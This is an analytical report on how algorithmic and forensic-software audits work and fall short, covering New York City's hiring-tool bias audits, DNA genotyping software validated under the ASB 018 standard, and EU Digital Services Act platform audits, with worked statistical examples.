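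Most of the employers sampled also hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants, and the law had been in force for only about four months. The difficulty of finding audit reports probably extends beyond this sample. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and only 31% of the documents they took for audit reports were audit reports. To establish a breach, an official would need to know which software the employer uses and how much its output counts in hiring decisions, and neither appears on a careers page.

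### Choosing the data

Once the law applies, the rules call for the auditor to use historical data on applicants, meaning records from real use of the tool. An employer can rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed its own, or if it has never used the tool before. The employers in the pool don't need to have been hiring for the same kind of job.

Pooling employers' records gives the auditor a larger sample, so chance affects the results less. It can also hide an employer whose results are much worse than the others'. Suppose one employer selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.50. The vendor pools these records with those of other employers, which together selected 2,450 of 4,900 women and 2,450 of 4,900 men. The pooled rates are 49.4% for women and 49.8% for men, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.99.

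If there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data, to leave room for best practices to develop. The published summary must explain where the data came from. Auditors can't fill gaps in the records by guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, because the department doesn't allow inferred data.

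*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) shows what auditors did with this freedom. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. It found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which the remaining 9% used.

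Some of the test data were useless for measuring bias. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. With large groups, random scores put every impact ratio close to 1, whether or not the tool is biased. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

Historical data had a different weakness, which was that Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They found identical results in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the same vendor, HireVue. The rules allow audits to pool data from several employers, so this may have been legal, but a JetBlue applicant who read the audit might have been seeing results largely for other companies' applicants.

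### Calculating the ratios

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of all its applicants who were selected, and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the department's worked example, a CV-screening tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.98.

The auditor repeats this for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and then for the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, so a full audit has 23 rates. The combinations matter because a tool could treat women and Black applicants reasonably well overall but still treat Black women badly. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, although employers can discriminate on those grounds too.

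The three sets of figures can also be checked against one another, and in the department's example they don't match. Its table of races shows 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of whom the tool selected, for a ratio of 0.97. Adding up the Hispanic men and women in the table of combinations gives 395 applicants and 172 selected, for a ratio of 0.84. Every other row adds up, so this looks like a slip in an illustration and has no legal effect. In a real audit, a mistake of that size could hide a large gap.

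Because every rate is divided by the highest one, a very small category can determine the ratios of all the others. In the department's second example, of 168 applicants, two categories tie for the highest rate at 75%. One consists of four men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, that category's rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for the other category, Hispanic men, would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the reason and still reports the category's size and rate. The four men make up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor would have to include their category's ratio.

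An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one that did. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, which employs Timko and Schmidt. The firm's method of combining results sometimes compared groups with one other than the most selected group. One other audit appears to have excluded groups under 2% as the basis for comparison but still reported their ratios.

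The choice of comparison group can change the result of an audit. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 42% of a third. Divided by the highest rate, the third group's ratio is 0.70. An auditor who divides by the second group's rate gets 0.84, and the third group appears to pass the four-fifths rule. This can be statistically reasonable if the first group contains only a dozen people, but the rules don't allow an auditor to do it without saying so and call the result an impact ratio.

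If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This avoids having to pick a cut-off, but employers rarely reject exactly half of their applicants. The platform's tool scored 350 women and 450 men. If 170 of the women and 230 of the men scored above the median, their scoring rates are 48.6% and 51.1%, and the ratio is 0.95. But recruiters interview only the top 50, and the ratio of interview rates, counting everyone who applied, is 0.52.

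An official could argue that the selection formula applies instead, since the tool's ranking decides who moves forward. That formula would include the people the filter removed, because it divides by the number who applied. But the rules state only that an auditor "may" calculate the rate this way. They don't specify which formula to use when one tool both scores and selects people, and the employer has an obvious interest in choosing the median.

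Auditors also need to check whether being selected helps or harms the applicant. Gerchick and colleagues left two kinds of tool out of their analysis of ratios, including one that looked for plagiarism, because being selected was bad for the applicant. If such a tool flags 5% of one group and 10% of another, the first group has a ratio of 0.50 but is better off.

### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

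The law sets no pass mark, so readers tend to apply the four-fifths rule from the 1978 US federal guidelines or ask whether chance could explain the gap. The two criteria can lead to opposite conclusions, as they do for the ranking tool's top 50.

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.82, which is above 0.8. To test for luck, the auditor assumes that the true rate is the same for both groups and estimates it from everyone together: 910 of 2,000, or 45.5%. The auditor then divides the gap between the two rates by the amount that such gaps typically vary by chance:

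z = (0.50 − 0.41) / √(0.455 × 0.545 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.09 / 0.0223 ≈ 4.0

By convention, a difference with a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a z of 4.0 or more less than once in 10,000 tries.

Suppose a smaller employer's tool selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only about 1.0. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, or about half the time under a more exact test for small groups. If the tool had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

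The table adds a third case, which uses the rates from the department's first example but gives the vendor 100 times as many applicants. The 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true ratio in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
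| 500 of 1,000 | 410 of 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.90 | 4.0 | Passes | Clear difference |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.33 to 1.47 | 1.0 | Fails | No clear difference |
| 66,700 of 139,000 | 55,500 of 118,100 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 5.0 | Passes | Clear difference |

The third case has the highest z and the smallest gap. The z value measures how confident the auditor can be that a gap exists. With enough applicants, a significance test will detect a gap too small to matter much, so the auditor still needs the ratio to measure its size.

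An official with time to investigate only one of the first two employers should probably choose the one with 2,000 applicants, even though only its tool passes the four-fifths rule. The gap there is almost certainly real, and 90 more women would have moved forward if the tool had selected them at the men's rate. The confidence interval for the tool's ratio also extends below 0.8, so the true ratio may not pass.

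The rules require the summary to include the number of applicants and the rate for each group. They don't require a significance test or a confidence interval, but a reader can calculate both from those figures.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants don't disclose their race or sex. Under the rules, the auditor leaves these applicants out of the calculation and reports how many there were. If more than a few are left out, the published ratio could be far from the true one.

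Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far. If x is the number of people whose group is unknown, the selection rate for any one group must lie within these limits:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The group's selection rate is at its lower limit if all the people of unknown group belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and at its upper limit if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 people known to belong to a group, another 50 people are of unknown group, and the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 0.5. The auditor reports a ratio of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. But the first group's true rate could be anywhere from 40/150 = 0.267 to 90/150 = 0.60, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20.

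This range assumes that the comparison group's selection rate stays at 0.5, which is also why the ratio can go above 1. If the true rate of the group being assessed were 0.60, that group would become the most selected. If some of the people whose group is unknown belong to the comparison group, its rate changes too, and the ratio could fall slightly further. With a comparison group of 100 people, the lowest possible ratio is about 0.52.

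It's unlikely that all 50 people belong to the same group, so the researchers also tried a more restrictive assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. An auditor could also narrow the range by using the tool's records, which show whether it selected the unknown applicants but not their race or sex. The table applies each approach to the same example.

| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
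|---|---|---|
| Any number could belong to the group, and any number could have been selected | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| 20 belong to the group, because it makes up 40% of the known applicants | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Any number could belong to the group, but the tool selected exactly 20 of the 50 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The last row is the most useful because it relies on a fact the auditor can look up. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report results for people whose group is unknown, which the rules don't currently require.

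Some demographic information was missing in 83% of the audits the researchers collected, and in several, people whose group was unknown far outnumbered the rest. The researchers calculated limits for every ratio they could, and 70% of those ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. Under the more restrictive assumption, the share fell to 28%.

Both percentages are shares of ratios that could be below 0.8 in the worst case for the missing people, not estimates of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. The 28% isn't clearly the better figure, because it rests on the assumption that people who withhold their details have the same mix of groups as those who give them, and the researchers' reading of earlier work suggested this is unlikely. But even on that assumption, more than a quarter of the ratios could be below 0.8.

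The department's example has the same problem, with 250 people of unknown sex or race alongside about 2,570 whose sex and race are known. It reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. If any number of the 250 could be Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

### What employers published

Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than 0.8 times that of a white group. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

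The 53% is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because an audit with 23 categories has many chances to produce a low ratio by accident. Suppose a tool has no bias and selects half of every group on average. In a category of 20 people, it will select seven or fewer about 13% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.70 or less against a comparison rate of 50%. An audit with five such categories has about an even chance of at least one failure.

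Wright and colleagues had found far fewer low ratios a year earlier, nine out of 386 in 13 reports. Part of the difference is that they counted ratios rather than audits, and a small share of low ratios can be spread over a large share of audits. Their count may also understate how often tools produce low ratios. In a companion study, audit firm employees said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began. The employer didn't answer when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

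An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise against publishing an audit. The penalty for a first violation is at most $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counting as a separate violation. The researchers put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.60 could cost much more if it helped rejected applicants win a discrimination case. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than unpublished ones would, and an official shouldn't treat them as typical of the tools in use.

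The audits that employers published were often incomplete. The rules require employers to publish the summary with the date they began using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits. They found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have missed the yearly deadline or stopped using their tools. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy lost access to the earlier results.

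A few companies also claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group, so readers couldn't check whether the ratios were meaningful.

Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on an audit that shows a low ratio. The recruitment platform's client could publish the 0.52, keep using the tool, and comply fully with that law. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but the department doesn't enforce them. It passes rejected applicants' complaints about bias to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

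## Checking an audit against the wording of its standard

An official who doubts a New York hiring audit can recompute the impact ratio, because the city's rules give the formula. Many standards only list the subjects an audit must cover, and an auditor can cover them all without finding out whether the system works. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) found this problem in American crime laboratories, which can test their DNA interpretation software against a standard called ASB 018.

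### What the software calculates

Forensic scientists compare DNA at a set of standard places, each called a locus. At each locus a person has two alleles, one from each parent, and laboratories number each allele by how many times a short sequence repeats in it. A swab from one person should therefore show no more than two alleles at a locus. A swab from a gun that several people have handled may show five or six, and a person who left very little DNA may not show up at every locus.

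Probabilistic genotyping software works out which combinations of alleles could have produced such a mixture, and how well each fits the signal's strength. An analyst enters the crime scene profile, the suspect's profile and settings that include an estimate of the number of contributors. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed DNA if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if an unrelated stranger contributed instead. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

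Suppose a gun's owner has alleles 12 and 13 at one locus, and a swab from the gun shows 12, 13 and 14. The analyst believes exactly one other person touched it. If no allele is missing from the result, that person must have a 14, which leaves three possible pairs. The figures below are invented.

| Second person's alleles | Share of the population | Probability of the observed signal | Likelihood ratio for a suspect with these alleles |
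|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | 4% | 0.8 | 23 |
| 13 and 14 | 2% | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 14 and 14 | 1% | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Any other pair | 93% | 0 | 0 |

The probability of this signal from a stranger is 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.035. For a suspect with alleles 12 and 14, it is 0.8, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.035, or about 23. If ten independent loci each gave this result, multiplying their ratios would give nearly 40 trillion.

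The ratio is not the probability that the suspect touched the gun. If, before the test, 100 people were equally likely to be the second person, a ratio of 23 raises the suspect's chance from 1% to about 19%.

### Why a laboratory has to find the software's limits

The example is easy because it has two people, one of them known, and no missing alleles. With five people and a trace of DNA, alleles overlap or go undetected, and analysts often miscount the contributors. When New York City's medical examiner tested one program in 2021, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Some real contributors to such samples then got ratios that wrongly suggested their DNA was not there. Relatives cause the opposite error, because a contributor's brother shares many of the same alleles and can get a high ratio even if the sample contains none of his DNA.

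Good results on samples containing DNA from two people are weak evidence of how the software will perform on samples from five. Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it on samples with known contributors and establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample on which it has performed acceptably. The range might be mixtures of up to four people with at least a certain amount of DNA. The developer's tests can't establish this range because performance also depends on the laboratory's equipment and analysts.

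*Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (ASB 018, 2020), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board, requires laboratories to test these systems on samples that represent their real cases, including poor-quality ones, to examine the settings that analysts choose, and to keep records. The word "shall" marks a provision as mandatory and open to audit. But the laboratory's own DNA technical leader approves the documents showing compliance.

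Jin and colleagues treat these laboratory tests as audits. The tests are not very independent, because the laboratory wants to use the software it is testing. In Colorado, the laboratory's quality director wrote that ESR, the developer, had submitted the summary and data files for the test.

### Five public reports

The researchers took all five reports they could find in a voluntary database run by the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors. Two came from New York City (2016 and 2021), and the others from Colorado (2018), Palm Beach County (2019) and Maryland (2024). All five concern a program called STRmix, which 91 US laboratories were using by March 2025, according to its developers.

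Jin listed every "shall" in ASB 018 that seemed relevant to a laboratory's own tests. Where the wording was ambiguous, Jin turned its most permissive reading into a question and looked in each report for a passage that would justify answering yes. All five reports passed. The team then labelled passages in the standard and its official factsheet to work out what the board wanted from each of the audit stages that Ojewale, Steed and colleagues had proposed. They compared the reports with those aims, then looked in the standard for the wording that had allowed each shortfall.

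| Stage | Aim, as the researchers understood it | What the reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test software and analysts together, on samples like those in real cases | Palm Beach and Maryland entered the true number of contributors when measuring errors; three reports had no mixtures designed to include relatives |
| Criteria | Fix acceptable performance in advance | Expectations such as "high" ratios for real contributors |
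| Testing | Measure performance on enough samples of varied types | Accuracy tests on one-person samples only; in Maryland, a precision test on a single four-person sample |
| Judgement | Decide which results are unacceptable and restrict use | No restriction by type of sample |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check and repeat the work | Samples often described only as "varying" in features such as the amount of DNA |

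Several reports called errors "not unexpected", which Jin and colleagues criticise as a way to avoid the word "failure". The laboratories have a partial defence on judgement, because correct arithmetic normally produces a few false positives. In the example above, 4% of strangers have alleles 12 and 14, and all of them would get a ratio of 23. If a program's probabilities are right, at most one unrelated person in 1,000 will get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A laboratory could therefore have calculated in advance how many false positives to expect. In Maryland's tests, false positives reached 1.3% and false negatives 16%. The report described these rates as expected, but it had not stated what rates would be too high.

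### "Address", "consider" and "limitations"

Under requirement 4.1.3 of ASB 018, a laboratory's studies "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. The standard defines precision studies as repeated analyses of the same data, which show how much the likelihood ratio varies. Palm Beach was testing version 2.6.2 of STRmix, but instead of measuring that version's precision, it cited its earlier tests of version 2.4 and its sensitivity and specificity studies. This addressed precision in the ordinary sense of "address", which doesn't clearly require a new study. A strict reviewer might still have rejected it because of how the standard defines precision studies.

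Under requirement 4.1.5, studies must "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A laboratory can comply by entering one contributor too many or too few for a few samples and noting whether the ratio rises or falls. It doesn't have to find out how often its analysts miscount, or how many wrong results follow. Palm Beach and Maryland could therefore measure error rates using the true number of contributors, which no analyst knows in a real case, and test the effect of miscounting in a separate experiment.

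Requirement 4.1.6 concerns the types and numbers of samples needed to show the software's "potential limitations and reliability". The standard never defines a limitation or requires the laboratory to record one. On the permissive reading, a laboratory complies if its report claims that its samples suited the intended use, and all five reports did so in their conclusions. Some laboratories did set another kind of limit, such as treating ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. That keeps weak results out of court, but it doesn't exclude a false ratio of a million from a sample the software can't handle.

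AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* comes closer to a definition, describing limitations in terms of the range of profiles on which the program works effectively. But it carries a notice that AAFS factsheets don't interpret the standards they summarise, so a reviewer can't hold a laboratory to that description. According to the AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, a commenter told the drafters that an FBI-sponsored group, the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), had already published clear definitions of the standard's terms.

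### A version that a reviewer could check

The requirement on miscounting could read as follows:

1. Before testing, the laboratory shall record the types of sample it intends to analyse, how many of each it will test and why, and the highest error rates it will accept.
2. The laboratory's own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors to each sample without knowing the answer.
3. The laboratory shall run the software with those estimates, with the true number, and with one person too many and one too few. It shall report the false positives and false negatives each time, by type of sample.
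4. The laboratory shall not use the software in casework on any type of sample that exceeded an accepted error rate when run with the analysts' estimates.

Suppose a laboratory accepts false negatives for up to 5% of real contributors and tests 40 five-person mixtures (200 contributors). The software misses 6 contributors (3%) when given the true number of contributors per mixture, but 24 (12%) when given the analysts' estimates. Under the present wording, the laboratory could report the 3%, note elsewhere that underestimates tend to lower the ratio, and keep analysing five-person mixtures. Under the new wording, it would have to stop until its analysts or its method improved, because 12% exceeds its 5% limit. A reviewer could check the result against the limit without training in genetics.

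The laboratory would still choose its own limit and could choose a lax one. But if it set it at 30%, a defence lawyer could read that figure out in court.

The same approach would help with the standard's annex, which calls for "sufficient studies" but sets no minimum number. Jin and colleagues treated two samples as enough to comply. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for sensitivity and specificity, and New York tested 40 in 2021. If all 17 mixtures gave correct results, the true share of mixtures with an error could be as high as about one in six, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 40, the upper limit would be about one in fourteen. A standard could require laboratories to publish that upper limit and let them choose the number of samples.

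### Claims of compliance in court

Federal judges in the United States decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The *Daubert* test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, lets them consider whether standards govern the method, so a claim of compliance with ASB 018 can help a prosecutor get evidence admitted.

In *United States v. Anderson*, prosecutors charged Hunter Anderson with illegally possessing a gun. The state police laboratory couldn't say whether the DNA mixture on the gun included his. A private company, Cybergenetics, analysed the data with its own program, TrueAllele, and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. To show that the program complied with ASB 018, the company produced a document that went through the standard paragraph by paragraph. The trial judge accepted the developer's document as evidence that the program met the standard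 (Brann, 2023). A version that Cybergenetics issued a few months after the ruling, *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems TrueAllele Casework System* (2023), is nine pages long.

Anderson's lawyer objected that TrueAllele had not been calibrated on a laboratory's past data in the way the annex to ASB 018 describes. Brann replied that the passage was only supporting information, and that it assumed calibration without requiring it. He was right that the passage does not require calibration, but it is doubtful that it was only supporting information, because the standard labels the annex "normative", which ordinarily makes it part of the requirements. Nathaniel Adams, who testified for Anderson, later became one of Jin's co-authors.

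A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2026 (Bove, 2026, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*). The court counted ASB 018 among the standards governing the method and left disagreements about compliance for cross-examination at trial. Anderson had already pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal, so no jury heard that cross-examination.

On compliance, the judge relied on a vendor's self-assessment against wording that is easy to satisfy. But compliance was only part of the case for admitting the evidence. The government also presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and similar ratios from five other programs. And a study of five STRmix reports does not show that anything was wrong with TrueAllele.

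When a laboratory has set an operational range, judges can compare the sample in a case with a stated limit instead of deciding whether the whole validation was good. Jin and colleagues cite *Ortiz* (2024) and *Johnston* (2025), in which federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the bounds that the laboratories' own tests had established. In *Lewis* (2020), a court admitted some results and excluded others on similar grounds.

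### How much the study can show

These cases also show that some laboratories set limits, so the five reports may not be typical. Because 91 American laboratories use STRmix, the researchers expect roughly 100 such reports to exist. The five they found share much of their wording, which the researchers attribute to a template from STRmix's developers and to SWGDAM's guidelines. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software, so they know it unusually well and may tend to notice its faults.

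The reading was deliberately permissive. It shows what a laboratory could do while still meeting the standard's wording, though an accreditation body might be stricter. Jin's list of requirements also leaves out 4.3, which requires a laboratory to base its rules for interpreting results on its own tests. A laboratory might have put its limits in those rules instead of the report, so the researchers would not have seen them.

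Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five predate it, so the study can't show that the standard made audits worse. It does suggest that laboratories had little need to change their practice. Those that had already tested their software were only "advised" to review that work, and a commenter in the AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018* (2018) objected that the draft didn't go far enough because it wasn't retroactive. None of the three laboratories with earlier reports had added an updated version to the database since 2020.

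Some evidence suggests that meeting the standard takes real work. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists a state laboratory in Austin as only partly compliant from October 2023 to May 2025. However, the provisions the laboratory had yet to meet concerned documentation and the final sign-off, not the tests themselves.

### Flexibility and the next edition

Laboratories have good reasons to want some freedom in what they test. A laboratory that never analyses mixtures of more than three people shouldn't have to test five-person mixtures, and detailed rules can favour one product. When SWGDAM proposed more specific guidelines, Perlin (2025), in *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*, objected that they centred on problems particular to STRmix. Perlin founded Cybergenetics, which sells STRmix's main rival, but the objection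 could still be correct.

The objection doesn't justify words like "address". Jin and colleagues want each laboratory to state its own range and criteria clearly enough for someone else to tell whether it met them. They don't ask for a single error rate or a fixed set of mixtures, so the technical choices stay with the laboratory. But the laboratory has more work to do, and it may have to turn away some samples that police want analysed.

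Firmer wording may come from two documents. SWGDAM's draft *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module* contains minimum requirements linked to the FBI's quality standards for DNA laboratories. The AAFS Standards Board is also revising ASB 018 itself, as its *ASB Newsletter* announced in September 2025. According to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025), the new edition will also cover how a laboratory develops and verifies its protocol for casework. That would be a natural place to require written limits on the software's use. In late November 2026, NIST's list of forensic standards open for comment, *open for comment at OSAC*, did not include a draft of the new edition, and the 2020 wording still appears to be in force.

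## Reading and comparing auditors' opinions

The laboratories in the DNA study all tested the same program, and each judged its own work. The EU's Digital Services Act allows a better comparison, because several outside firms audit similar companies every year under the same law. By comparing their reports, an official can find out how each firm interpreted the law, what it tested, and how much the opinions depended on which firm did the audit.

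### From 75 duties to one opinion

The Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires them to undergo the yearly audit, which checks whether each company met its duties under the Act. These include handling users' complaints, protecting minors, labelling advertisements, and explaining recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what users see. The companies must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or democratic debate. The audit also covers any codes of conduct the company has signed under the Act. The company later publishes the report without its confidential passages.

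A 2024 European Commission delegated regulation sets detailed rules for how firms carry out these audits. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion has to explain why.

This rule makes the overall opinion a poor guide. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), produced by a firm that itself audits platforms, counted 19 negative overall opinions among the 23 reports published in 2025. If a platform has 75 independent duties and a 6% chance of a negative opinion on each, which was the average share that year, it will get a negative overall opinion 99% of the time (1 − 0.94⁷⁵). Even with a 1% chance on each duty, it will get one 53% of the time. An official therefore has to read the opinions on individual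 duties.

Auditors who offer "reasonable" assurance, the higher of the two levels in IAASB's standard, don't all mean the same thing by it. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), an audit of the social network X, follows guidelines from ISACA, an association of IT auditors. FTI used its own definition of reasonable assurance: "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. A year later, BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* applied IAASB's standard to the same company.

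### Benchmarks that the company writes

Many of the duties depend on words such as "timely" and "frequently", which the Act doesn't define. The delegated regulation requires platforms to give auditors their benchmarks, or working definitions of such words, which auditors use in setting the audit criteria. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel read most of the 19 first-round reports and found that auditors rarely went beyond the platforms' definitions. In its Facebook audit, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added the company's definitions where there were any. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

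Facebook's benchmark for handling complaints in a "timely" way was 72 hours. Its threshold for the duty to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content was seven infringements in a year, which triggered a 24-hour block. EY did not publicly question either figure. In the second round, Google also took responsibility for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks" when an auditor examined its app store.

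A platform held to a strict benchmark can receive a worse opinion than one held to a lax benchmark, as with the limits that companies set for themselves under ISO/IEC 42001. Holznagel argues that auditors must judge compliance with the Act itself, and that the regulation lets them use a company's metrics but not its interpretation of the law. The regulation is ambiguous enough that the audit firms can disagree. Publishing the benchmarks has some value because outsiders can now object to the seven infringements, which they couldn't have known about before.

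### Three audits of the same duty

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, all by EY, and on TikTok, by KPMG. The four reports run to about 180 pages and cover August 2023 to June 2024. The researchers chose three duties that an auditor can't check properly from documents alone: giving users control over recommendations, not profiling minors for advertising, and not targeting advertisements with sensitive data such as health or political opinions. Two researchers read every report in full. The team then recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusion for each platform and topic in a 12-cell grid, and settled disagreements by discussion.

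The Act gives users the right to choose and change their preferred option for recommendations at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible". The table combines the study's findings with those of the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, which compares audits of six platforms' recommender systems.

| | YouTube (EY) | Facebook (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
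|---|---|---|---|
| Company's definition of "directly and easily accessible" | None | "Intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points" | Within reach of the main feed, or an intuitive click away; part of the definition is secret |
| Auditor's test | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options; inspected code | Questioned managers; looked for the control on the service | Walked through the options; checked their effect; sought evidence for the whole period |
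| Conclusion | Positive | Positive | Negative, because evidence on changes to the system was incomplete |

Suppose a platform's control works on the day of the audit, but an update had disabled it for two months the previous winter. EY's test on Facebook would show that the control appears on the screen, and its test on YouTube would show that the control works. Only KPMG's approach could uncover the two-month outage. KPMG did find that TikTok's options changed the recommendations, so its negative opinion reflects missing evidence rather than a failed control. A reader who saw only the last row would rank TikTok below Facebook, although KPMG had asked more of TikTok than EY asked of Facebook.

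Facebook and Instagram may have had a real fault of this kind. Very large platforms must also offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. According to Holznagel, campaign groups had pointed out that the platforms didn't keep a user's choice of this version, but EY didn't mention the problem. EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements for other platforms. A positive opinion on recommendations therefore covers the control and its description, and is little evidence about the system behind them.

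The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers the YouTube test the most robust of the six and suggests that other auditors adopt it. Its comparison also shows how much the definitions of "easily accessible" differ. For Snap, the term meant available to all users. Pinterest first showed the option as a pop-up on its home page, one click away. The institute's summary of EY's work on Pinterest lists a sample change to a Facebook recommender system, so either the institute made a mistake or EY carried over text from another client's report.

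### When the definition decides the result

The ban on profiling minors for advertising applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. Meta took this to mean the user's stated age. YouTube used several data sources, and EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy figure.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 users under 18, of whom 30,000 gave an adult's date of birth. Under Meta's definition, the platform complies fully if it shows no profiled advertisements to the other 70,000. But suppose its software already classifies 20,000 of the 30,000 as probably minors. If "reasonable certainty" includes those classifications, the platform breaks the law by showing profiled advertisements to those 20,000 children. Meta has a respectable argument for its reading, because the Act doesn't oblige platforms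 to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. But EY's opinion depends on which reading is right, and EY let Meta decide that.

The auditors relied on three different kinds of evidence about advertisers' use of sensitive data. On YouTube, EY checked that advertisers had no option to select such data. On Facebook and Instagram, it noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords. None of this evidence would reveal an advertiser who targeted people with an illness by selecting seemingly unrelated interests that correlate with it.

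Solarova and colleagues conclude that the results may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' compliance. Their evidence is too limited to support a stronger claim. KPMG appears only once in the sample, as TikTok's auditor, so readers cannot tell whether its findings reflect its own habits or the state of TikTok's records. The researchers describe their four reports as the complete set from major social media platforms, but Holznagel counts eight such platforms in the first round, including X, whose auditor differed most from the others. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, which may leave out detailed tests.

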